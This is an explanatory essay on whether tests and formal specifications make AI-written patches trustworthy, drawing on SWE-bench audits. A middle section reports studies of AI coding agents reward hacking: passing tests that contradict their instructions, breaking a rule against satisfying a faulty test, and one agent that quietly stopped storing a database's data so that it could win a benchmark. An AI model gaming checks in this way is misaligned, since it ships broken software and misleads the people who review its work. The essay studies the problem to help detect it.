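# Whether tests and formal specifications make AI-written software easier to trust than human-written code

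## What is being compared: reading code, testing it and proving it

Before anyone relies on a program, somebody has to decide that its instructions are right. Programmers have mostly done this by reading one another's code, which they call code review, and by testing it, which means running it on sample inputs to see whether the results are correct. A few projects use a more demanding method called formal verification, in which people write down in a mathematically exact language what the program must do, and a machine checks a proof that the code does it. AI systems generate code faster than people can review it, as Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*, so programmers may have to rely on tests and proofs where they used to rely on reading. Some programmers expect that AI-written code, if a machine has checked it, will deserve more trust than code people write by hand.

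### Trust and the feeling of confidence

Trust here means justified confidence that a program does what its users need. Engineers have used similar definitions for decades. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". They recognized that a system can fail either because it breaks its specification or because the specification never properly described what the system was for. The international standard on software assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a stated claim, and counts the results of both tests and inspections as evidence.

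Programmers can feel confident in code that is insecure. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave security-related tasks to people with and without an AI assistant of that time. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A later experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), found overconfidence both with and without an assistant. No participant produced fully secure code, though most were confident that they had, and the assistant made no statistically significant difference to how people rated their own work.

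Accepting code is also different from trusting it. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object to studies that measure trust in an assistant by how often developers accept its suggestions, since acceptance also depends on other factors, such as time pressure. They borrow from philosophers a distinction between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted thing can do. Someone who has read forged performance reports may have good reason to trust a system and still be wrong, while someone with no evidence may guess correctly. A test result or a proof is also a performance report, and its value depends on how reliably a favorable report indicates a good program.

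### One small program

Consider a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. In the programming language Python it might look like this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function stores the first number as `best`, goes through the list, and replaces `best` whenever it finds a larger number. Suppose an earlier version began with `best = 0`. That version works unless every number in the list is negative, such as −5 and −2, in which case it returns 0. A user reports the fault, and a programmer or an AI system proposes a patch to replace that line. A patch is a proposed change to an existing program, usually to fix a reported problem or add a feature.

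Reading the patch catches only the problems the reader notices. An experienced reviewer might object that Python's built-in `max` function already does the same job, which no test or proof would reveal. But a reader can also miss a serious mistake. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by a developer of the proof language Lean, recounts how Heartbleed, a single mistake in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users. In an experiment reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-generated assertions, which are lines stating a condition that should hold at some point in a program. They were right about 74% of the time when the assertion was correct and 49% of the time when it was incorrect, and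 they reported similar confidence in both cases.

Testing replaces the reader's attention with a run of the program. A test suite is a set of inputs, each with a check on the result. Here are two tests for the function:

```python
assert largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9
assert largest([7]) == 7
```

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide every test into an input, the program, its output, and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. In the test on 3, 9 and 4, the oracle is the comparison with 9. The oracle is usually the difficult part because it requires a way to determine the right answer. Mughal and Bilal say people should ask what they could cite to defend the verdict of any AI-supplied oracle. For 3, 9 and 4, they could cite the list. But if an AI system had filled in the expected results by running the old version of the function, its test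 for −5 and −2 would require the answer 0, and the correct patch would fail.

Both the patched function and the old version pass the two tests above. A test suite checks only the inputs that somebody chose, and here nobody chose a list of negative numbers. One more test would expose the mistake, but a programmer who overlooked negative numbers when writing the code may well overlook them again when writing the tests, and no set of tests can include every list a user might supply.

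A formal specification deals with all of them at once. It is a statement, in a language with exact meaning, of what a program must do, and for this function it consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what must hold before the code runs: the list contains at least one number. (On an empty list the function would crash, and the specification leaves it to whoever calls the function to see that this never happens.) The postcondition is what the code then guarantees about its result:

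- the result is in the list;
- no element of the list exceeds the result.

Neither requirement is enough alone. A function that always returned the first element would return something in the list, and a function that found the largest number and added one would return something that no element exceeds. Together, the two requirements leave only one possible answer. If two numbers qualified, each would be in the list, so neither could exceed the other, and they would be equal. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example program in the language Dafny, has the same precondition and two-part postcondition, along with a proof that the answer is unique. Specification adequacy is the degree to which a specification captures what people want from the program and rules out wrong behaviour. A vacuous specification is one so weak that wrong programs satisfy it.

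A proof is an argument that the code meets its specification on every permitted input, which here means every list with at least one number. The proof for the patched function goes roughly like this. At the start, `best` is the first number, so it is in the list. Each step either leaves `best` alone or replaces it with a larger number from the list, so `best` stays in the list and is never smaller than any number the loop has already passed. When the loop ends, it has passed every number, so `best` is the largest. This argument holds for lists of any length, with or without negative numbers. It fails at the first step for the old version, because the starting value of 0 need not be in the list. Attempting the proof therefore exposes the mistake even if nobody has thought of negative numbers.

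A verifier is a program that checks mechanically whether code meets its specification on every permitted input. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program, the proof checker, confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The checker establishes only that the code and specification agree. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) warn in *MutDafny* that specifications are as prone to error as code, and that a flawed one can lead to a verified program that misbehaves. The specification is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof's apparent guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the verifier, the model of the machine and any unverified code around the proven part.

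### Tests and specifications on one scale

The line `largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9` states exactly what the function must do for one list. A test is therefore a partial specification. Lahiri places tests and full specifications on one scale, which runs from single examples, through conditions that a program checks while it runs, to logical statements that need a verifier, and finally to specifications complete enough for a machine to generate the code from them. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) makes a similar point about testing. To use a test, engineers need to know only whether it should pass on the current version of the program, which requires far less information than a full specification, though they may disagree even about that.

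The middle of the scale is easy to see with the largest-number function. A programmer can write its postcondition as two lines of Python and run them after each call, with `result` standing for whatever the function returned:

```python
assert result in numbers
assert all(n <= result for n in numbers)
```

These lines state the full postcondition, but running them checks only the lists they are run on. They can also serve as the oracle for a million randomly generated lists, so nobody has to work out the answers by hand. If the lists varied in length, some would contain only negative numbers and would expose the bug in the old version. How much a specification requires is therefore separate from how many inputs the code has been checked on. A proof covers many more inputs than tests can, but the specification it uses may still require too little.

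A formal specification can also be exact without matching what the user wants. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Some users would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, and others 1, 3, 4, with both copies of 2 removed. A programmer could write a formal specification for either reading, and a verifier could accept a proof that the code meets it, but only the user knows which reading was meant.

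### Accepting wrong code and rejecting right code

Any check used to decide whether to accept a patch can accept wrong code or reject correct code. A test oracle that always gives the correct verdict is difficult to obtain in practice, according to *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026).

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe an incorrect AI-written patch that passed its tests. The patch was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, which is supposed to raise an error when a user creates a point with imaginary coordinates. Because of a fault, it also raised the error for ordinary coordinates whenever the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The patch skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off, which removed the unwanted error but also let users create points with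 imaginary coordinates. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests used to accept it, whether or not it is correct.

Tests can also reject correct code. There is good evidence of this from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, screened by people, in which a patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the problems and found material faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, so the share across all 500 is presumably lower. In one case, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so patches that solved the problem without creating a function of that name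 failed.

Verifiers also reject some correct code. A course file from the University of Utah contains a Dafny function that builds the list of whole numbers from −n to n − 1, finds the largest element, and guarantees a result of at least n − 1. The guarantee is true, but Dafny accepts it only after the programmer adds a line that mentions the last element of the list, as a hint about which element matters. Such a rejection makes extra work for someone, whereas wrong code that is accepted reaches the users. Proved code can be wrong only if there is a fault in the trusted base, most obviously an inadequate specification.

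### Four kinds of code

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expresses a popular view when he says he would choose AI code over "handcrafted code (with all its artisanal bugs)" if the AI system could prove its code correct. People who argue this way are usually comparing AI code that has a proof with human code that has only been reviewed and tested, so both the author and the evidence differ. Code by either author can come with or without a proof, and all four combinations exist.

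| Author | Review or tests, no proof | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| People | OpenSSL at the time of Heartbleed | seL4, the core of an operating system: 8,700 lines of code, with a proof that took 20 person-years |
| AI | A 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks | A version of the compression library zlib, with a proof that decompressing compressed data restores the original |

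Kleppmann gives the human example with a proof, and *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* gives both AI examples. One could make the same table with a demanding test suite in place of the proof.

What a comparison shows depends on which pair in the table is compared. The talk *Provably Safe AI* contrasts AI code requested in plain English, which might have bugs, with AI code that comes with a proof that it meets a person's formal specification. AI writes the code in both cases, so the comparison shows what the proof adds. To find out what difference the author makes, one would compare human and AI code with the same kind of proof of the same specification, or with the same tests. The popular claim compares AI code that has a proof with human code that doesn't. Both the author and the proof differ, so if the AI code is more trustworthy, the proof could be the entire reason.

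## What a passed test suite shows about an AI-written patch

Most AI-written code comes without a proof, and the usual evidence that it works is a passed test suite. How strongly a pass suggests that the code is correct depends partly on the tests and partly on how often its author gets tasks of that kind right. SWE-bench is useful for studying both because its procedure is public and several research groups have rechecked its results.

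### How SWE-bench reaches a verdict

SWE-bench consists of problems that the developers of 12 Python projects have already solved. Wang and colleagues give its full size as 2,294 tasks. The 500 in SWE-bench Verified remained after 93 developers, hired by OpenAI, removed tasks whose tests were too specific or had nothing to do with the problem. Every task follows the same steps:

1. The AI system receives an issue, which is the written report in which somebody described a fault or asked for a change.
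2. It also receives a snapshot of the project's repository, meaning all of its code, as it stood before the developers dealt with the issue.
3. It edits the code and submits the edits as a patch, without seeing the tests that will decide the result.
4. The benchmark applies the patch to the snapshot and adds the tests that the developers wrote or changed for their own fix.
5. At least one of these tests fails on the original snapshot and has to pass now, which shows that the patch did something about the issue. Most tasks also have tests that passed before and have to keep passing, which shows that the patch did not break what they check.
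6. If all of these tests pass, the task counts as solved.

Nobody reads the patch, and the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for that fix. Wang and colleagues found accepted patches that fail other tests in the same project.

### Two gaps in the tests

When developers fix a fault, they usually add a test or two like these to confirm that the fix works, not to grade other people's patches. They have only one patch to try at that point and know how it works, so they have little reason to imagine other ways of getting the fix wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-ABS* that such tests verify one specific patch, whereas a benchmark has to separate right patches from wrong ones among everything that anyone might submit.

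Yu and colleagues name two reasons wrong patches pass tests. One is a coverage gap, where the tests never run some of the code the patch affects. The other is a semantic blind spot, where the tests run the affected behavior but don't check it properly.

Their example of a blind spot comes from Django, a framework for building websites. In response to an issue, Django's developers changed how it passes a database password to the client program for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Django now puts the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program passes to another when starting it. Environment variables can hold only text, so the developers' fix first converts the password to text. Their test used the password `secret`, which is already text. Twenty-five AI-written patches for the same issue left out the conversion and still passed. They would fail on a site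 whose settings gave the password as a number, such as 12345. The test ran the faulty line, but with an input that could not reveal the mistake. Passwords are normally text, which is probably why nobody thought to test a number.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, describe a coverage gap in the same framework. Django has a function called `escape`, which replaces special characters so that a web page can display them safely. Another function, `urlize`, turns web addresses into links and has to undo that replacement first. To resolve an issue, the developers changed the output format of `escape` and updated `urlize` to match. One AI-written patch changed only `escape`, so `urlize` still used the old format. The patch passed because the tests checked only the output of `escape` and never ran `urlize` on escaped text.

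A programmer can find coverage gaps with a tool that lists the lines no test has run. Blind spots are harder to find because the affected lines look tested. In slides on their study, Yu and colleagues sorted 100 wrong patches that had passed the original tests. They attributed 46 to faulty logic and 29 to incomplete fixes, like the one that left out `urlize`. Another 13 confused one type of data with another, as with the password, and 12 went wrong on extreme or empty inputs.

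### From a pass to a probability

Suppose that right patches pass a test suite 95% of the time and wrong ones 25% of the time. These numbers, like all the others in this example, are invented. It is tempting to conclude that a patch which passes is very likely right, but that also depends on how many right patches there were to begin with. If 60% of attempts at a task are right, then

chance that a passing patch is right = (0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.25) = 0.57 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 85%.

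If only 5% of attempts are right, the same calculation gives 0.0475 ÷ 0.285, or about 17%. The tests are equally good in both cases. On the harder task there are simply so many wrong patches that those slipping through outnumber the right ones five to one. Here are the same figures for 2,000 easier tasks and 2,000 harder ones, with one attempt at each:

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
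| Right patches | 1,200 | 100 |
| Right patches that pass | 1,140 | 95 |
| Wrong patches that pass | 200 | 475 |
| Share of passing patches that are right | 85% | 17% |

Together the tests accept 1,910 patches, of which 1,235, or about 65%, are right.

Now suppose the AI system can try each task up to ten times and submits the first patch that passes. Nearly all the easier tasks end with an accepted patch. So do about 1,930 of the harder ones, since the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.715 to the tenth power, or about 3.5%. For any single task, an accepted patch is as likely to be right as before. But the harder tasks now account for almost half of the accepted patches, up from 30%, so about 2,023 of the 3,930 accepted patches are right, or roughly 51%. Retrying raised the number of right patches from 1,235 to 2,023, but it nearly tripled the number of wrong ones, from 675 to 1,907.

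The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If a model kept repeating the same mistake, retrying would add fewer passing patches, both correct and incorrect. The calculation also assumes that the tests for harder tasks are as good as those for easier ones, and some evidence suggests that they are at least no better. The best system that Yu and colleagues considered solved 46% of tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 79% on the easier SWE-bench Verified. Their method found tests to strengthen for 65% of the Pro tasks they sampled and 50% of the Verified ones. A company that moves its AI agents from routine fixes to difficult ones should therefore expect a pass to be weaker evidence that a patch is correct, even if its tests are as thorough as before.

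### When the author works toward the tests

The example also treats the 25% as a fixed property of the tests. That is reasonable if the patch's author is trying to solve the problem and sometimes fails, but an author who is trying to get the tests to pass can raise the figure. Researchers call this reward hacking, which is earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. If every wrong patch passed, 59% of the accepted patches on the easier tasks would be right, slightly below the 60% we could have assumed without running any tests.

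It is usually hard to tell from a pass whether this has happened. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) got around this by altering the tests in existing benchmark tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and report any test that conflicted with them, so every pass violated the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks adapted from SWE-bench with one expected result changed, and 2.9% of the time on short programming puzzles altered in the same way.

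GPT-5's pass rate on puzzles whose tests contradicted one another fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest. A strict prompt had much less effect on the larger impossible SWE-bench tasks, lowering the rate from 66% to 54%, but giving the model a way to hand the task back to a person reduced it to 9%. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. So retrying can make individual patches worse, as well as letting additional hard tasks into the accepted pool as in the invented example.

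These models are now old, and the newest ones differ widely in how often they reward hack. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured reward hacking by AI agents in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* are 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

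Circumstances can change the rate even for a single model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to satisfy it. They could report the test or submit correct code that failed it. Among agents that ran on one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid traced much of the variation to a single sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Adding it raised the number of agents that broke the rule from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Many software projects have this policy, and an agent working on one could easily learn of it. Agents that saw a teammate's violation marked as accepted broke the rule 94% of the time, so ten passing patches from one team of agents may be much weaker evidence than ten independent successes.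 Claude Opus 5.5, however, never broke the rule, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted violation.

The way rule-breaking passes are counted can greatly change a measurement of a model's ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if rule-breaking passes counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regarded neither number as a robust measurement.

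Passed tests can be misleading even when the agent has broken no rule. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs from written descriptions, with visible tests for each feature on its own. They held back other tests that used the features in combination, as the descriptions required. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can group rows, while a hidden test would require both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Anthropic's Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program, and giving agents more steps to search for improvements did not remove it. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, since an agent that honestly built every feature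 but fitted them together badly would show the same gap. In either case, the visible tests are misleading for someone deciding whether to accept the program.

### The database that did not keep its data

A program can pass every test without serving its purpose, as a story that circulated in 2026 shows. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an AI agent that sped up a database sixfold by "quietly abandoning the requirement to store data". A week earlier, *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) gave a longer account and credited a conference talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, also describes the case and cites the original source, an earlier paper from the same group titled *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu,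 Krentsel and colleagues, 2026).

Liu and colleagues were developing Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write a database from scratch for one particular use and improve it over many rounds. The database was a key-value store, which saves each value under a key and returns it on request. After about 12 rounds without progress, its speed on a standard benchmark jumped about sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found that the program wasn't storing the values. The benchmark had generated them with a formula, and the program was using that formula to recompute each value on request. The correctness checks compared each returned value with the original, and the two always matched. Real users' data follows no such formula, so the program could not have returned it.

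The first source differs from the later versions. Nobody had written down the requirement that the agent violated. Krentsel and colleagues say that few people would think to state that a database must store what its users give it, and they admit that they had not. The problem arose in an early trial of a research prototype, not in a working database. The researchers caught it by reading the code, which tests are supposed to make less necessary. They might have missed it if the gain had been 10% instead of sixfold.

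More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the program returned the right answer to every request the benchmark could send. Liu and colleagues recommend test values with hidden randomness, which no program can recompute, and tests that restart the database and check what data survives. They also gave Jitskit an AI auditor that periodically inspects the code for shortcuts and writes tests to block them.

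### Making the tests stronger

Better tests help most when correct patches are rare. If the tests in the invented example let through 5% of wrong patches instead of 25%, the chance that a passing patch is correct would rise from 85% to 97% on the easier tasks and from 17% to 50% on the harder ones.

The simplest protection against an author who writes code to pass the tests is to hide them. When Zhong and colleagues did so, violations fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, presumably because visible tests help to explain what a task requires. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the ordinary tasks but prevented only some of the violations. Lorica's suggestion to keep some tests out of the agent's reach is a sensible compromise. But hiding a test does not make it more thorough. SWE-bench hides its tests, and the 25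 wrong Django patches still passed them. A hidden suite also loses some of its value each time an author can resubmit after failing it, for the same reason that retries did harm in the invented example.

To find out what a test suite misses, programmers can use mutation testing. They make small deliberate changes to a correct program and see whether the tests notice. Take the function from the previous section that returns the largest number in a list, with its two tests on the lists 3, 9, 4 and 7. If someone changes `>` to `<`, the function returns 3 for the first list, and the test catches it. If someone changes the starting value back to 0, both tests still pass, which reveals the missing test for negative numbers. Li and colleagues applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, using both fixed rules and an AI model to alter the developers' fixes. For 77% of the tasks, at least one altered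 fix passed all the tests. They then generated 1,014 new tests for 211 of the tasks, each of which accepts the developers' fix and rejects at least one altered version that had got through. (Researchers also mutate programs to look for weak formal specifications.)

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that blind spots are the larger of the two gaps. Asking an AI model for more tests strengthened the test suites for 190 tasks. Adding tests aimed at lines that no test had run raised the total only to 198, while mutation raised it to 251.

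Some altered programs that pass the tests are still correct, however. If someone changes `>` to `>=` in the largest-number function, the function replaces a number with an equal one and returns the same answer as before, so it should pass every test. Yu and colleagues use a vote among three AI models to tell such harmless changes from real faults. Tests can also be too strict. New tests modeled on the developers' fix may require details unrelated to the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message, and so reject a patch that solves the problem differently. Both groups screen their tests for this, again partly with AI models.

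Property-based testing replaces hand-picked examples with a general rule and many generated inputs. Checking a million random lists against the postcondition, as described earlier, is one example. In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends stating what should never happen and then generating thousands of cases designed to make it happen. For the Django issue, the rule could be that the database program always receives the password from the settings as text. Testing this rule would expose the 25 wrong patches if some of the generated passwords were numbers rather than text. If the person writing the generator also assumed that passwords are text, all 25 would pass thousands of tests instead of one. The rule can also be insufficient. "Reading a key returns the last value saved under it" is a good general rule for a key-value store, and Jitskit's program satisfied it on every value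 the benchmark produced.

Some programmers nevertheless trust generated tests more than code review. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a workflow with heavy testing and no code review, and reports much higher quality than in any workflow that relied on review. This is the experience of one programmer who spent a decade at a company with unusually good test processes, and the result may depend on having people who know what to test. AI agents cannot yet reliably replace such people. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from plain-English specifications for 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%.

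If a trusted program already does the same job, testers can compare the two programs on the same inputs instead of writing rules. Python's built-in `max` could serve as the reference for the largest-number function, and Osmani recommends the method to anyone replacing an old system with a new one. Wang and colleagues used a version of it to examine patches, having an AI model search for tests on which an AI-written patch and the developers' own fix gave different results. This exposed the SymPy patch that let through imaginary coordinates. A difference calls for a closer look but doesn't prove the patch wrong, because issues often leave details open. When Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of the patches that behaved differently, they judged fewer than a third to be certainly wrong.

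Comparing a program with a reference version, like all testing, covers only the inputs somebody runs. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a database whose tests never store a value as large as four megabytes, so nobody knows whether the old and new versions treat such values alike. They add that the reference may contain faults, which a faithful copy would preserve. This is certain to be a problem for a bug fix, because the old program is wrong on exactly the inputs that matter. A new feature has no old program to compare it with. The developers' fixes in SWE-bench exist only because somebody had already solved the problem.

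## How often tests accept wrong AI patches

Since 2024, several research groups have applied stricter checks to AI-written patches that SWE-bench counted as solutions. Their estimates of the share that fall short range from about 8% to about half. The estimates differ mostly because the groups checked for different things, and some of the patches they rejected were actually correct.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fixes

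Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined 251 patches that had passed all their tests on the full SWE-bench. The agent SWE-Agent wrote them using OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading combination at the time. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the developers' fix, then discussed their disagreements. They found 78 patches (31.08%) suspicious because of weak tests: 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions than the developers had. In another 82 cases (32.67%), the solution already appeared in the issue or in the comments under it. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's benchmark score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

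That fall combines two problems, copied fixes and weak tests. A fix copied from the issue is poor evidence of GPT-4's ability, but it may work, so only the 78 weak-test patches bear on whether tests accept wrong code. Even among those, a patch that changes a different file isn't necessarily wrong. Aleithan's (2025) master's thesis on the same 251 patches, *SWE-Bench+*, lowered the weak-test share to 24.70%, or 62 patches. For the patches in SWE-bench Verified, the share fell from 22% to 17%. Since the patches had not changed, the revision gives some idea of how much such figures depend on judgment.

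SWE-bench Verified had this problem even though people had screened its tasks. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, notes that the annotators measured only whether tests wrongly reject a valid patch, not whether they accept a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues took 877 patches that three newer AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and ran each project's full test suite on them. They found that 68 of the patches, or 7.8%, failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed. This count excludes failures that concerned only coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results when rerun. It is the most reliable figure in the literature because the projects' own developers wrote the tests. It is also an underestimate, because it includes only mistakes that those tests could catch.

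To look for other wrong patches, the researchers used the AI-written comparison tests described in the previous section. In these tests, 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' fixes, and the full test suites had missed 215 of those. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 fixed the reported problem but broke something that had worked before.

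One of the undecided cases came from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user reported that saving a certain kind of figure to a file crashed the program. The AI-written patch stopped the crash by leaving out the figure's link to its canvas, the surface where the program draws it. The link stayed empty when the figure was loaded again. The developers' fix kept the canvas available after loading, but it was unclear from the issue whether a fix had to do this.

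Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the 877 patches were wrong. If the rest of the 260 were wrong as often as those in the sample, about 74 of the 260 would be wrong. Another 23 failed the full test suite but showed no difference in the AI-written tests, for a total of 97. This calculation treats every undecided patch as right. Treating them all as wrong would raise the estimate to 31%, so it depends mostly on the undecided patches. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the raw counts and treat the extrapolation as conditional on the sample.

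### Strengthening the tests

In the largest of these studies, Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, from the 30 top-ranked agents on its public leaderboard at the end of 2025. They ran the patches through test suites they had strengthened with the methods described in the previous section. They report that the new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

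An earlier set of additional tests, from a project called UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. Because the patches were the same, a low reported rate of wrong patches can simply mean that the tests weren't thorough.

Of the accepted patches, 19.78% were wrong. The same data can be used to work out a different figure, the share of wrong patches that the tests accepted. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those attempts deserved to fail and the new tests were also right, 6,143 attempts did not solve the task, and the original tests accepted 2,184 of them, or 36%. For the top agent alone, the tests accepted 83 of 189, or 44%. The invented example in the previous section assumed 25%. The top agent's figure is probably higher partly because better agents make fewer of the mistakes that ordinary tests catch, so the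 tests miss a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

All of this assumes that the new tests reject only wrong patches. Yu and colleagues took three precautions against tests that demand irrelevant details of the developers' fix:

- They had an AI model look for tests that were tied to one solution and rewrite them more generally.
- They collected altered versions of the developers' fix that AI models judged to be harmless, and loosened any test that rejected one.
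- They inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 tasks with tests that were still too specific, and corrected or removed those tests.

The results above come from the corrected tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks with faulty tests still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15% of the total, so the finding doesn't depend on how well the researchers repaired those tests. As Wu and colleagues point out, 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, is the share of tasks that had a faulty new test. The researchers describe it as their rate of wrongly rejecting valid work, but it doesn't measure how many correct patches the final tests reject.

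In a small study from November 2026, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang rechecked 90 patches for Django. The strengthened tests had accepted 30 of them and rejected 60. AI agents applied a set of written rules to each patch, and the researchers checked the agents' work. They concluded that 3 of the 30 accepted patches were wrong, because the developers' fix handled some input that the patch did not. They also concluded that 8 of the 60 rejected patches were correct. Seven of these had failed over a detail such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message, and one had failed because the test itself was broken.

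The strengthened tests therefore accepted some wrong patches and rejected some correct ones. Far more patches pass these tests than fail them, so if the same error rates held for all 11,041 patches, correcting the errors would raise the share counted as wrong. Three patches out of 30 are too few to establish this, but the recheck gives little reason to think that 19.78% is far too high.

In the same paper, 55 of the 90 patches counted as wrong after the corrections, and 52 of those had a failing test to examine. An AI model classified the behavior that each test checked as required by the issue for 6 patches, not required for 32, and unclear for 14. No person has confirmed these classifications, and code can be faulty in ways that an issue doesn't mention. For example, the Django issue about database passwords didn't mention passwords that are numbers, but a site with such a password would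 still have broken. If the classifications are roughly right, though, many of the "wrong" patches did what the issue required and failed on something its author hadn't specified.

Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an AI reviewer could catch wrong patches that the tests had missed. Two of them work for a company whose software uses such reviewers. The team had Claude Opus 5.5 review the patches without seeing the tests or the developers' fix. At the highest effort setting they tried, it accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Adding such a reviewer would therefore remove only about half of the wrong patches that pass the tests, though some of those it accepted may deserve to pass.

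Tests also accept wrong patches from newer models. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, where its patches passed the benchmark's tests on 85% of the tasks. For about a quarter of the passing patches, they found a counterexample, a specific input that the patch handles wrongly. That share is higher than Yu and colleagues found for older agents, but the two groups searched in different ways, so the difference doesn't show that newer models write worse patches.

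Reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is wrong even when they have a counterexample. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar search in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks used to train coding agents. Two of the researchers separately inspected 15 patches that had passed their tests but that AI models had flagged as wrong, with a counterexample for each. One researcher agreed that 10 of the patches were wrong, and the other agreed that 12 were.

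### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers who run an open-source project decide which patches to merge into its official code, and they care about more than whether a patch works. In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches roughly as they would review real contributions. They were not told whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They would have merged only about half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness.

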